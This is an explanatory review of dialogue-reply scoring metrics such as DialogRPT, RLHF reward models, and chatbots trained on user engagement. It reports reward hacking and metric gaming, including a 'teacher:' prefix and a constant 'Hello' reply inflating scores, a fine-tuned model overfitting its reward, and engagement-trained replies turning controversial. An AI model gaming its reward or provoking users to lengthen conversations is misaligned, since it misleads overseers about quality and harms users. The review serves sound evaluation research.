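Hicke, Masand and colleagues (2023, *Assessing the efficacy of large language models in generating accurate teacher responses*) got their best results from OpenAI's GPT-4. According to the organisers, the team submitted the same GPT-4 replies twice, once as written and once with "teacher:" in front of each. The table shows DialogRPT's scores for both versions, the winning system (NAISTeacher) and the real teachers.

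| Replies | Updown | Relevance | Human-or-machine | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 with "teacher:" | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| NAISTeacher | 0.48 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| The real teachers | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

The label carried no information for the student, but it gave GPT-4's replies the highest Updown score and the highest combined score in the competition. The relevance score fell, but not enough to cancel the gain, and BERTScore barely changed. The labelled replies finished third overall and qualified for the human evaluation, while the unlabelled ones finished sixth.

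Tack and colleagues called the effect unanticipated and did not explain it. Perhaps short scripts with named speakers are a familiar form of joke on Reddit, and the Updown model had learned to score that format highly. An increase of 0.12 is large, given that the other nine submissions had Updown scores between 0.32 and 0.48.

Baladón, Sastre and colleagues found an even simpler exploit. *RETUYT-InCo at BEA 2023 Shared Task* describes their experiments with several openly available language models, the best of which had a combined DialogRPT score of 0.35. The organisers report that in this team's tests, a program that answered every message with "Hello" got the best Updown score, so the Updown model was rating a greeting in the middle of a lesson above replies that taught something. DialogRPT's lack of a common scale does little to explain this, since all the systems in such a test answer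 the same messages.

The feedback models were not designed to check relevance, and the full formula multiplies Updown by a factor that might have penalised "Hello". However, the "teacher:" label raised the combined score as well, so the same defence does not apply to it.

The real teachers' replies had a lower combined score than eight of the ten submissions. Human raters partly agreed with this ranking, so it isn't clearly a third failure. Tack and colleagues recruited 298 people who worked in education and spoke English as their first language, and excluded five who always picked the same option. The raters compared replies in pairs and chose which sounded more like a teacher, which showed more understanding of the student and which helped the student more. On average, they ranked the real teachers below all three finalists. Some said the teachers' typos and spelling mistakes were unprofessional.

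NAISTeacher came first in the human evaluation and used DialogRPT as its developers had intended. It generated candidate replies with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using several prompts, and sent the one that DialogRPT ranked highest. This is the most encouraging result for DialogRPT in the competition. NAISTeacher's high automatic score means little, because the same metric had chosen the replies, but the human raters judged them separately. It is less clear how much the ranking contributed, because the runner-up also used carefully designed prompts, without any DialogRPT ranking, and the organisers credit good prompts for the success of both.

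NAISTeacher's developers also noticed that DialogRPT often scored complete answers higher than hints that would have let students work out the answer themselves. Full answers are usually more useful on a forum, but in a lesson they can deprive students of practice.

### Training a model to raise the score

Gao and colleagues had suggested using DialogRPT scores as a reward in reinforcement learning, and Hicke and colleagues tried it. They first trained a small version of Flan-T5, a Google language model, to imitate the teachers, then trained it to raise a reward that was half BERTScore and half Updown.

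On the conversations used for validation, the trained model had a DialogRPT score of 0.71, slightly above GPT-4's 0.69. On the test conversations its score fell to 0.34, while GPT-4 had 0.70. (The organisers' Updown scores for GPT-4 were 0.40 and 0.52, so the team must have calculated its scores differently, and only the comparisons within its own results are useful.)

Hicke and colleagues thought the model had learned to "hack" the reward on the validation data. The results fit memorisation better than a general exploit, because a trick that worked on any conversation, as the "teacher:" label apparently did, should have kept the score high on the test too. The model's BERTScore also fell, from 0.89 to 0.66. The team suspected that the drop came partly from the way the organisers had cut long lessons into short samples, or that the test conversations were of a different kind. Many of the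 released samples overlapped, and although the team had tried to remove overlaps between its own training and validation sets, some similarity may have remained.

The high reward therefore did not carry over to new conversations. The experiment doesn't show whether Updown is a good training target, because the model never learned to score well on it in general. The team's fine-tuned models also tended to produce stock replies such as "thank you" and "okay", the kind of dull reply that rankers were supposed to prevent.

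Tack and colleagues concluded that future competitions needed metrics designed for teaching. In a later competition, described in *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (2025), teams assessed replies instead of writing them. Language models had given these replies to students who were confused or had made mistakes in mathematics, and the teams assessed them using criteria chosen for their value in teaching.

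### Comparison with a GPT-4o judge

Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe were among the developers of NAISTeacher, and their 2025 study tested DialogRPT, the metric that had ranked its replies. They used two collections of rated replies, one with 100 DailyDialog conversations and nine replies to each, the other with 60 TopicalChat conversations and six replies to each. The TopicalChat ratings came from the same source as those in the study by Yeh and colleagues, so this part again largely repeats an earlier test.

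They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0 means the rankings agree on half the pairs, and a tau of 1 means they agree on all of them. The last two columns of the table convert tau to the share of pairs in agreement, assuming no ties. UniEval is an evaluation model trained partly on material derived from TopicalChat. The GPT-4o judge is OpenAI's general-purpose model, instructed to score each reply from 1 to 5.

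| Metric | Tau, DailyDialog | Tau, TopicalChat | Pairs, DailyDialog | Pairs, TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialogRPT | 0.016 | 0.184 | 51% | 59% |
| UniEval | 0.349 | 0.487 | 67% | 74% |
| GPT-4o judge | 0.562 | 0.616 | 78% | 81% |

DialogRPT did no better than guessing on everyday conversation. The GPT-4o judge agreed with raters at a rate close to the 79.2% that DialogRPT reached in its developers' own test, and the judge did not need to learn the weights from ratings of the same kind.

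Vasselli and colleagues also compared DialogRPT's weighted feedback models with ratings of content, its relevance model with ratings of relevance, and its human-or-machine model with ratings of naturalness (or grammar, for DailyDialog).

| Component | Tau, DailyDialog | Tau, TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback models | −0.008 | 0.156 |
| Relevance | 0.162 | 0.075 |
| Human-or-machine | −0.082 | 0.120 |

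The Alexa Prize chatbot Proto had used the human-like scoring but not the feedback models. These figures only partly support that choice. The relevance model was the most useful component on DailyDialog but the least useful of the three on TopicalChat.

The researchers then tested how easily the remaining metrics could be fooled. They had already dropped DialogRPT because its correlations were low and it could not check whether a reply used a set of given facts. In the tests, some of which the competition had inspired, they added speaker labels such as "teacher:" to real replies, scrambled the grammar or repeated earlier parts of the conversation. They also tried fixed replies such as "Hello". Because DialogRPT was not included, the evidence that speaker labels fool it still comes from the one case in 2023.

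Newer metrics had some of the same weaknesses. On DailyDialog, speaker labels succeeded against the GPT-4o judge 27% of the time, partly because the judge often gave the original and altered replies the same score. Weighting each possible score by the probability GPT-4o assigned to it broke many of these ties, and the success rate fell to 3%. Repeating the conversation succeeded against UniEval 76% of the time.

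### Why the scores transferred poorly

Vasselli and colleagues blamed DialogRPT's training data, arguing that Reddit may not represent the full range of conversation and that votes and reply counts may not reflect the coherence, relevance and engagement that raters look for. The first explanation seems plausible, since all the feedback came from public threads from 2011 and 2012, while most of the tests used short private chats.

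Two results suggest that Reddit text was not the main problem. DEB, one of the best metrics in the comparison by Yeh and colleagues, was also trained on a large body of Reddit conversation, and then on relevant replies that people had written and irrelevant ones designed to be hard to spot. DialogRPT's results varied widely within DailyDialog, from 0.489 on set A to 0.000 on set C. Reddit is no more similar to one set than to the other, so the difference must come mostly from the replies and the ratings.

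The second part of the explanation, that votes and replies measure something other than what raters judged, has better support. Most of the ratings were for overall quality, and a reply can be good without making anyone want to answer it. Ghazarian and colleagues trained the engagement model from *Predictive Engagement* on human ratings of engagement instead of votes, but in the tests by Yeh and colleagues it did about as badly as DialogRPT on single replies. Its correlation was higher than DialogRPT's on four datasets and lower on five, and on set C of DailyDialog it was −0.133. Replacing votes with deliberate ratings of engagement thus brought no clear improvement. The comparison is slightly unfair to *Predictive Engagement*, because Yeh and colleagues left out the relevance measure that its developers had combined with it but kept DialogRPT's human-like models.

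The human-like models had helped greatly in the developers' preference test, but that test apparently used only replies by DialoGPT, the generator whose text the human-or-machine model had learned to recognise. In the 2023 competition, the human-or-machine model gave every submission a score of at least 0.95. NAISTeacher's machine-written replies averaged 1.00 and the real teachers' replies 0.99. A factor that is close to 1 for every reply has almost no effect on the ranking, so the ranking depends more on the feedback models.

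The missing common scale probably lowered the correlations too, but not by enough to explain most of the gap. GRADE also learned from comparisons between a better and a worse reply, yet it was among the best metrics for single replies.

DialogRPT did worst on FED, where contexts averaged 86.5 words, but the 50-token limit in DialogRPT's training may not explain this. When Yeh and colleagues grouped replies by context length, DialogRPT's correlation with the ratings rose as contexts got longer. They attributed this to GPT-2, the model underlying DialogRPT, which seemed to handle long text better than the models behind most other metrics. FED's replies came from much better chatbots, so there were fewer obvious errors to detect, and most other metrics had low correlations there as well.

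Length bias can explain some of DialogRPT's failures on DailyDialog but not those on PersonaChat, where its scores were almost unrelated to length and still did not match the ratings.

Noise in the human ratings is the weakest of these explanations. It limits how high any metric's correlation can be, but the limit is the same for every metric on a given dataset, and the best of the other metrics reached correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5 where DialogRPT was near or below zero.

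### Engagement labels from other reactions

Two later metrics also learned about engagement from people's behavior in conversations, but used different labels. EnDex (2022) used people's reactions to a message, and WeSEE (2023) used remaining depth, which is how much of the conversation came after a message. Both papers report that their metrics correlate better with human ratings than earlier metrics did.

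Remaining depth is closely related to DialogRPT's Depth. The main difference is that it labels each message without comparing it to another reply to the same context. It can therefore work in a chat between two people, where each message has only one answer and nobody votes. The label then depends on whether the other person kept talking, not on how many strangers saw the message.

Labeling messages by remaining depth removes the effects of display order and herding, but it brings back some of the problems of counting turns. Remaining depth falls steadily as a conversation goes on, so a message near the end gets a low label however good it is. It is also high when a conversation drags on because of a misunderstanding. If such labels nevertheless predict ratings of engagement well, then DialogRPT's poor results are evidence against using a forum audience's reactions to predict the overall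 quality of replies in private conversations, not against learning from reactions in general.

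## What RLHF shares with feedback ranking and what it changed

RLHF uses the same formula as DialogRPT to turn comparisons into scores. But in RLHF, hired people make the comparisons, and developers use the scores to change the chatbot itself.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

In DialogRPT's loss, the probability that a reply with score a beats one with score b is the sigmoid of the gap between them, as dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(a) shows:

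exp(a) / ( exp(a) + exp(b) ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−(a − b)) ) = sigmoid(a − b)

This is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, which estimates competitors' strengths from the results of pairwise contests. A competitor's chance of winning is its strength, here exp(a), divided by the sum of the two competitors' strengths.

Reward models for RLHF use the same formula. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, write the loss as log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good)), which equals −log sigmoid(r_good − r_bad). *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) credits the use of paired comparisons to Stiennon and colleagues, who in 2020 trained models to summarise text. *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites Ouyang and colleagues, who applied RLHF to instruction-following models in 2022, and an earlier OpenAI team.

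Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues published that earlier work, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, in 2019, a year before DialogRPT. They asked people to pick the best of four texts, so their formula has four terms in the denominator. If the scores are 1.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, the first text has a 51% chance of being picked. With only two texts, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

The two approaches seem to have developed in parallel. Gao and colleagues cite neither Ziegler nor Stiennon, and present their loss as contrastive learning, a general method of training a model on the differences between examples. Askell and colleagues do not cite DialogRPT. Gao and colleagues used comparisons to cancel out the effects of busy threads and popular subreddits, whereas Ziegler and colleagues used them because they had found that people struggled to give consistent numerical grades.

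DialogRPT is also built like an RLHF reward model. In both DialogRPT and the reward model that *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* describes, a language model processes the context and the reply, and a new output layer turns the language model's internal state at the last token into one number.

### Picking the best reply or training on the score

Sending the best of n sampled replies leaves the generator unchanged, while RLHF adjusts its parameters. Both change which replies users receive, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures by how much. It is the average, over replies the changed chatbot sends, of the logarithm of each reply's new probability divided by its original probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and zero means no change.

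For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence follows from a short calculation. Let u be the share of the generator's replies that score lower than a given reply. Any of the n samples can be the winner, and the other n − 1 must all score lower, so selection multiplies the reply's probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the replies sent gives

KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

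Tied scores can only lower the figure, so it is an upper bound. Ziegler and colleagues give KL values for two models they trained with reinforcement learning to continue book passages, one in a vividly descriptive style and one in a positive style. The table shows how many samples best-of-n selection would need to move a generator equally far.

| Case | Samples, n | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Alquist, choosing among DialoGPT's replies | 5 | 0.8 |
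| DialoGPT with its reverse model | 16 | 1.8 |
| Equivalent of the descriptive model | about 1,100 | 6 |
| Equivalent of the positive model | about 60,000 | 10 |

Best-of-n selection can make a particular reply at most n times as likely, because the generator still has to write that reply in one of its n attempts. If a generator copies the user's message once in 10,000 replies and a flawed scorer gives copies the highest score, a chatbot that picks from 16 samples sends a copy at most 16 times in 10,000. Reinforcement learning on the same score has no such limit and can make copying the chatbot's normal behaviour. This probably explains why DialoGPT parroted its users only after reinforcement learning.

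The limit protects against rare mistakes, but not against a bias that affects every set of candidates. For example, sixteen replies nearly always differ in length, so a scorer's bias toward long replies will affect almost every choice.

Selection is also slow, because the chatbot has to write n replies to send one. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, measured the delay on a task where a program asks questions to identify a picture. Sampling whole questions and choosing the one with the highest estimated value took 22.1 seconds per dialogue. Using similar estimates to guide each word took 5.1 seconds and gave slightly better results. With reinforcement learning of the kind Ziegler and colleagues used, nearly all of the extra work happens during training, and the chatbot then writes only one reply.

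### Two ways to keep replies plausible

Since reinforcement learning has no built-in limit, developers usually add one. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the model being trained, π, gave a reply a higher probability than the original reference model, ρ, did:

R = r − β log( π(reply | context) / ρ(reply | context) )

Here r is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average penalty over replies is β times the KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues took the idea of this penalty from Jaques and colleagues, whose work included training chatbots on people's implicit reactions in conversation. RLHF therefore has a documented link to engagement signals, though not through DialogRPT.

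Moving r inside the logarithm shows which model earns the most:

R = −β log( π(reply | context) / ( ρ(reply | context) × exp(r/β) ) )

The average of R is highest when π has the same shape as the expression below the line, because a KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions match. The optimum is therefore

π(reply | context) ∝ ρ(reply | context) × exp(r/β)

The first factor, ρ, is how likely the reply was before training, and the second, exp(r/β), rises with the reward model's score for it. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) includes work with two colleagues that treats this kind of training as Bayesian inference, with ρ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

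DialogRPT also multiplies two factors, a feedback score and the human-like score π₀. In both formulas, a very implausible reply scores low overall even if its preference score is high. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only style and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, just as DialogRPT relies on the human-like model for relevance.

However, ρ and π₀ measure different things. Many replies to the same context can have a human-like score close to 1. The reference probability belongs to one exact wording, and all possible replies have to share a total of 1. Suppose a bland reply has a reference probability of 0.02 and a reward of 0, while a more specific one has a probability of 0.0001 and a reward of 1. Both might have a human-like score of 0.9, in which case DialogRPT would decide between them on feedback alone. In the KL formula, the result depends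 on β:

| β | Weight of the bland reply | Weight of the specific reply | More likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.00027 | Bland, by 74 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 2.2 | Specific, by 110 to 1 |

A strong penalty therefore preserves the generator's bias toward common phrases, which response ranking was meant to correct. It also preserves any other flaws in the reference model, because it penalizes differences from that model rather than from human replies. The human-like model had learned to give low scores to typical DialoGPT replies, so it could correct some of those flaws.

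The reference probability is harder to exploit, though. The classifier from the 2021 follow-up to DialogRPT classified mock-biblical nonsense as human-written, but a reference model would presumably give such a sentence a very low probability, so a chatbot that wrote it often would receive a large penalty.

DialogRPT also benefits from the reference model, because its candidates are sampled from DialoGPT, so a reply that DialoGPT is very unlikely to write will almost never be a candidate. The human-like score is an additional check, closer to a second reward than to a KL penalty.

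The KL formula also avoids a problem with DialogRPT, whose scores have no common scale across contexts. Adding a constant to every reward in one context multiplies all the factors exp(r/β) by the same amount, so the optimal probabilities do not change. The spread of the rewards does matter, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have a variance of 1 on the reference model's text.

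A penalty can't correct a flawed reward model. Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for news summaries. With that value, one extra unit of reward makes a text about 22,000 times as likely at the optimum, relative to its original probability. Actual training stops short of the optimum, but the formula still allows a flawed score to do a lot of harm. In an experiment by the same researchers with an automatic measure of positive sentiment, letting the model move further from the reference increased the reward but made the text less natural.

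### What the labels measure

The loss works the same way for any source of comparisons, so the methods differ mainly in their labels. The table compares DialogRPT's feedback data with the labels Ziegler and colleagues collected.

| | DialogRPT | Ziegler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Reddit users who chose to read a thread | Workers hired through the company Scale AI |
| Their task | None; they vote or reply for their own reasons | Pick the best text according to written instructions and examples |
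| What they see | One or more replies, with scores and display order | Four texts written for the same context |
| Writers of the texts | Reddit users | The language model, before or during training |
| Amount of data | 88.1 million pairs | About 5,000 choices per writing style and 60,000 per summary task |

Researchers made DialogRPT's pairs by comparing the feedback counts of Reddit comments years later, so a Reddit user may never have seen one of the two comments in a pair. In RLHF, paid judges see all the options together, so they don't miss one because another had an early lead or a better position on the page. A developer can also ask them to judge a quality that matters for the product, such as accuracy, instead of inferring it from what forum users enjoyed.

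Paid labels are noisy. On four-way choices, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired workers on 38% of choices about sentiment and 46% about summaries of Reddit posts. Even so, 5,000 choices were enough to train a model to write positive continuations that other workers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time. This weakens the claim by Gao and colleagues that labelling conversations for a ranker would be too expensive. However, style is easier to judge than engagement, and a chatbot has to handle many more situations.

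One comparison in the same study resembles a test of existing feedback against purpose-made labels. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write positive text using a classifier built from Amazon reviews, then compared it with the model trained on 5,000 human choices. Workers preferred the second model in 77% of contexts. Product reviews differ greatly from fiction, so part of the gap may come from the change of subject. The second model also had an advantage because the workers judged by the same instructions that had guided its training labels. Reddit votes have similar weaknesses as labels for private conversation, since people cast them in a different setting and judge by different criteria.

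Labelling the model's own text also lets researchers update the reward model during training, as the model's text becomes less like the examples the reward model first learned from. Ziegler and colleagues collected new labels during training and retrained the reward model 19 times after the first round. For summaries, workers preferred the result to a version trained only on labels for the original model's text in about 65% of cases, though the researchers warned that variation between training runs might explain much of the gap. New labels made no clear difference for the two writing styles. DialogRPT's vote data could not grow this way because Reddit users were not voting on DialoGPT's replies.

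The summary experiments also show how paid labels can go wrong. The trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, yet workers preferred its summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. They liked a program that copied the first three sentences even better. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some workers checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. A copied sentence, like a popular joke on Reddit, could be rated highly for reasons other than the quality developers wanted.

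Gao and colleagues collected 5,000 deliberate judgements in DialogRPT's human preference test, about as many as Ziegler and colleagues used for one writing style. They used them only to fit three weights, not to train a reward model.

### Reddit votes as practice for reward models

Developers can combine votes with paid labels. Askell and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained reward models first on large public datasets and then on small sets of more relevant comparisons. The first stage, which they called preference model pretraining, used Reddit comments, answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and Wikipedia edits that removed vandalism.

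The Reddit part contained 1.1 million training pairs. The two conversations in each pair differed only in the last comment, and the one whose last comment had more upvotes was the winner. This closely resembles DialogRPT's Updown data, but Askell and colleagues mention no limit on the time between comments and no minimum gap in votes. They relied more on choosing good communities, such as r/askscience, r/changemyview and r/explainlikeimfive, and removed comments by bots. Their models could read 1,024 tokens, compared with 50 in DialogRPT's training.

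The researchers then changed the form of the data. From each pair, they made two new ones by putting a label in front of each comment:

- For the comment with more upvotes, the version labelled "good" beats the version labelled "bad".
- For the comment with fewer upvotes, the version labelled "bad" wins.

The model therefore learned to sort comments into two classes rather than place them on a single scale. Compared with using the original pairs, this raised average accuracy across several later tasks by 5 percentage points when the second stage had 500 comparisons, and by 2 points when it had 5,000.

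Askell and colleagues suggested that learning a detailed ranking from one source can interfere with learning another. They tested this with 676 symbols in an arbitrary order. Pretraining on a slightly shuffled version of the order helped a model learn the correct one, but beyond a certain amount of shuffling, pretraining was worse than none. Pretraining only on whether each symbol belonged in the top or bottom half worked about as well as pretraining on a moderately shuffled order. If Reddit's ranking of replies is a shuffled version of the ranking a chatbot needs, it is safer to pretrain on a rough division into good and bad replies than on Reddit's exact order.

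Pretraining on all three sources improved accuracy for models above roughly a billion parameters, especially when they were later finetuned on only 500 comparisons. It did not appear to help smaller models finetuned on so few, and DialogRPT has only 355 million parameters. The combined data were about 70% Stack Exchange, so this result is weak evidence about Reddit votes in particular. The researchers show the gain from Reddit alone only in graphs, but they report that each source helped on later tasks, which were judging summaries, choosing sensible continuations of described events and answering questions about ethics. None of these tasks tested conversation directly.

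A further comparison separates the effect of the votes from that of the text. Language-model training on the upvoted comments alone did about as well as no pretraining. Adding training on the vote comparisons gave clearly better results for both summaries and described events. This is better evidence than DialogRPT's that votes contain useful information beyond the wording of popular comments, because Gao and colleagues never ran an equivalent test.

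However, the comparisons did not work well alone. A model pretrained only to pick the comment with more votes had a small early advantage but eventually did worse than one with no such pretraining. Askell and colleagues suspected that it had learned superficial features, such as length and word frequency, and that training a model to predict the text as well forced it to learn more about language. This may also explain DialogRPT's length bias, since its training also used only comparisons, but nobody has tested DialogRPT with text prediction added to its training.

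Askell and colleagues also replaced the losing Reddit comments with text written by a language model. This helped more than pairs of human-written comments on the described events and somewhat more on summaries, but the results on ethics were mixed. They thought practice in recognising machine-written text might explain the gain, because the first two tasks contain it.

### Upvotes as the reward itself

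Snell and colleagues used Reddit votes more directly. They trained programs on 4 million comments to write replies that would get a positive score. A comment earned a reward of 10 if its score was positive and 0 if it was negative, because typical vote counts vary so much between subreddits. But this also treats a comment with 2 points the same as one with 2,000.

Implicit language Q-learning trains only on existing comments. It estimates the expected reward given the text so far and the expected reward after each possible next token. A token's advantage is the second estimate minus the first. The program then multiplies the token's probability under an ordinary language model by exp(β × advantage). This resembles the KL formula applied token by token, except that a larger β here gives the reward more influence.

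The table shows how the replies changed as β increased. A separate model, trained on other comments from the same data, predicted whether each reply would get a positive score. The average reward is ten times the share of replies predicted to get one. Entropy measures variety, and zero means the program always writes the same thing.

| Training method | Average reward | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
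| Imitating all comments | 4.87 | 127.65 |
| Imitating only comments with positive scores | 7.06 | 100.77 |
| Q-learning, β = 1 | 6.29 | 39.11 |
| Q-learning, β = 4 | 7.47 | 7.91 |
| Q-learning, β = 8 | 9.05 | 1.55 |
| Q-learning, β = 32 | 9.83 | 0.18 |

At the highest setting, the program received almost the full reward but lost nearly all its variety. Its entropy was 0.18 nats, equivalent to choosing among about 1.2 equally likely replies. Imitating the comments with positive scores gave 44% of the gain in reward and kept most of the variety.

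A simpler version of the method shows how a learned score can fail when a program relies on it too heavily. This version predicted rewards from the existing comments without estimating how better choices of later words could raise them. Its average reward was 6.23 at a β of 1 but fell to 0.09 at a β of 8, where the entropy was zero. The program had settled on text that scored well on its own estimates but that the separate model almost always rejected.

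Replies with high predicted votes could still be rated toxic. Snell and colleagues checked the programs trained on upvotes with OpenAI's toxicity filter, scoring each comment 0 if harmless, −5 if moderately toxic and −10 if toxic. The average was −5.00 with no measurable variation. The filter apparently rated every reply as moderately toxic, which would make sense if the program kept repeating a few phrases. A program trained only to avoid toxicity still had an average upvote reward of 9.07. The data evidently allowed replies that were both harmless and likely to score well, but the upvote reward did not train the program to prefer them.

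Nobody checked the upvote results against human opinion. In early trials, people could not reliably judge which replies would get upvotes. Snell and colleagues blamed the lack of context and the raters' unfamiliarity with Reddit, and noted that many replies were short phrases such as "Yes" or "Thank you". They do not cite DialogRPT, so their work is another parallel, but it comes close to the experiment Gao and colleagues had proposed.

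### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

The basic RLHF method has changed little. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes training a reward model with a pairwise loss, then using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The model typically receives the reward once, at the end of the reply, while the penalty applies to each token.

Another common method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model. It solves the KL formula for the reward, which gives β log(π/ρ) plus a term that depends only on the context. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this extra term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reply's reward from the other's. The loss for a preferred reply w and a rejected reply l is then

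−log sigmoid( β log( π(w)/ρ(w) ) − β log( π(l)/ρ(l) ) )

Training on this loss changes the chatbot's own probabilities directly. Besides the reference model, it needs only a set of comparisons, which can still come from votes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, for example, trains judges on Reddit votes.

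## Training chatbots on user engagement after 2022

By 2023, companies with popular chatbots no longer needed Reddit to find out how people react to a reply. They could see whether their own users kept talking, asked for a different answer, pressed a reaction button, or came back the next day. These engagement signals come from the person the chatbot was answering, whereas most Reddit votes come from onlookers.

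### Why developers wanted their own users' reactions

The developers mainly argue that hired annotators are the wrong judges. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a Meta study, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that annotators follow researchers' guidelines and may not share everyday users' priorities. User reactions also cost almost nothing and cover whatever people use the chatbot for. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) goes further and proposes that deployed models should keep learning from users' replies. Its method improved on strong baselines, although the experiments used a fixed set of conversations rather than a live chatbot.

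User reactions avoid several faults of Reddit votes. The user has normally seen the reply, and there are no earlier votes to follow or rival comments higher up the page. The replies are also machine-written, so the data include machine mistakes, which DialogRPT's feedback models were not trained on.

DialogRPT was trained on pairs of replies to the same Reddit message, which cancelled out the effect of a busy thread. A private chat usually has only one reply to each message, so most developers who use chat logs instead train a classifier to predict whether a reaction will follow. The classifier has to learn how much of the reaction is due to the reply and how much to the situation.

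People also react more readily in some situations than in others. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates whether a user likes a reply from whether the user does anything about it. A copy, a like or a share requires both:

P(reaction) = P(user likes the reply) × P(user acts, if they like it)

Suppose 60% of users like a piece of code and 20% of those copy it, while 90% like a few words of sympathy and 1% of those copy them. Then 12% of users copy the code and 0.9% copy the sympathy. A model trained on copying would score the code much higher, even though fewer people liked it. The absence of a signal is also ambiguous, since a Reddit comment without votes may have had no readers, and a chat user may be satisfied with a reply without pressing anything.

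### Conversation length and return visits

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) applied response ranking to Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The reward model, a small version of GPT-2, had almost the same design as DialogRPT and chose each reply from four candidates.

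The researchers got their labels from 50 million partial conversations. One label marked a reply as engaging if the user then wrote a set number of further messages. Another marked a reply as unengaging if the user pressed the button for a different reply, which the researchers call a retry. They tested each label, and a combination of the two, on separate groups of new users for 30 days. The table shows the percentage change compared with the same chatbot without a reward model.

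| Reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Retries | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Not retry the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Continue and not retry | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. One explanation, familiar from the Alexa Prize, is that people also keep writing when a chatbot has misunderstood them, whereas a retry is nearly always a complaint. Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points. If these margins are standard errors, the difference between the first two rows is about twice its standard error and probably real, but the combined label's lead over the retry label could be chance.

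DialogRPT's signals were not interchangeable either. The Chai result matters more in practice, because a company that judged its chatbot by session length would have chosen the label that was worst for retention.

Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the maximum of four stars in 84% of their ratings, so a top score did little to distinguish the best replies. A reward model that predicted four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error, while models that predicted at least two or at least three stars lengthened them by 9% to 10%. Avoiding bad replies evidently mattered more than finding excellent ones. Jaech and colleagues had similarly found that disliked comments on Reddit were easier to recognise than popular ones.

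Each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, compared with 5 points for a tenfold increase in the size of the reward model. With 24 million examples, conversations were about 50% longer. The abstract claims up to 70%, but the largest gain stated in the results is 54%, part of which came from switching to a different generator. Conversation length also depended on reply speed, not just wording. Adding one second of delay to each reply shortened conversations by 3%, and adding two seconds shortened them by 6%.

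Irvine and colleagues regard engagement and entertainment as the purpose of a social chatbot, so they measured success by how long people talked and whether they returned. Those measures cannot show whether the replies were better in any other way.

### Replies that provoke and replies that say goodbye

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) compared signals from users' reactions with people's judgements. They used 3.1 million replies that BlenderBot, a public research chatbot from Meta, sent between August 2022 and January 2023. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict the user's next reaction, had BlenderBot write 20 candidate replies, and kept the one with the highest score. Five crowdworkers then compared each chosen reply with an ordinary BlenderBot reply.

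The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 label the replies for undesirable traits, and its labels matched their own more than 90% of the time. In the table, the preference margin is the percentage of comparisons the new reply won minus the percentage it lost.

| Signal used to choose the reply | Preference margin | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
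| BlenderBot's own probability | +3.0 | 43.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| User replies at all | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User is positive, at least 5 words | +6.5 | 41.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| User is joyful, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Crowdworkers saw no improvement when replies were chosen to keep the user writing, and this method produced the most controversial replies. Pang and colleagues suggest that such replies may provoke the user into answering again. Chai's continuation label is essentially the same signal, so longer conversations on Chai were not necessarily better. However, the two chatbots and their users were very different, and nobody ran the same check on Chai's replies.

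The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 replies per method. With so few replies, the rise in controversial ones from 17.0% to 24.5% could be partly chance. The difference between 24.5% for the reply signal and 8.5% for the joy signal is too large to attribute to chance.

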